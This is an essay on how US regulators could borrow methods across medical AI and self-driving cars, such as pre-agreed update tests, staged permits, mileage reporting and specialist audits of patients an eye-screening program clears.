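In the United States, medical AI systems undergo more testing before release, while more of the evidence about self-driving cars comes afterwards. Part of this difference is sensible, because researchers can measure an eye-screening program's errors on a few hundred patients with the disease, but measuring a car's rate of fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Other differences have more to do with history. An independent examiner could test cars before they carry passengers.

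Regulators could borrow the predetermined change control plan for driving. New software would have to pass tests agreed between the company and a regulator, including encounters with school buses, floods and closed lanes. The company could then release updates without waiting for permission each time. The main objection is that waiting for approval can leave a known fault on the road, but an agreed plan reduces this problem because it can allow urgent repairs in advance. The tests would not catch every fault, but they would make it harder to release an update that failed in a situation already known to be dangerous.

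Regulators could also treat a major change in operating conditions as a new intended use. A company with a good record on city streets would then need separate evidence before taking passengers onto freeways, just as the maker of an eye test needs separate evidence before the test is used on children. Every operator should have to publish its mileage, because its crash reports are of little use without it.

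Medicine could systematically count failures during use, as autonomous driving does. American device makers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but a missed disease is much harder to notice than a crash. A patient may lose her sight years after a negative result, and her doctor may never connect the two.

Regulators could check how many cases a program misses by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the people it clears. If 5% of patients had retinopathy and IDx-DR were as accurate as in its trial, specialists who re-examined 1,000 cleared patients would expect to find seven or eight missed cases. If its sensitivity had fallen to 70%, they would expect to find about 17. These examinations would cost money, but they would also find disease in people who had wrongly been told they were well.

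California's staged permits would suit medical chatbots too. A company could begin in a few clinics, with a doctor watching every conversation, as in the AMIE trial, and then move to reviewing conversations afterwards. It could serve the public only if the error rate stayed low. The regulator could send the company back a stage after a bad update, which would be quicker than proving that the whole product should leave the market.
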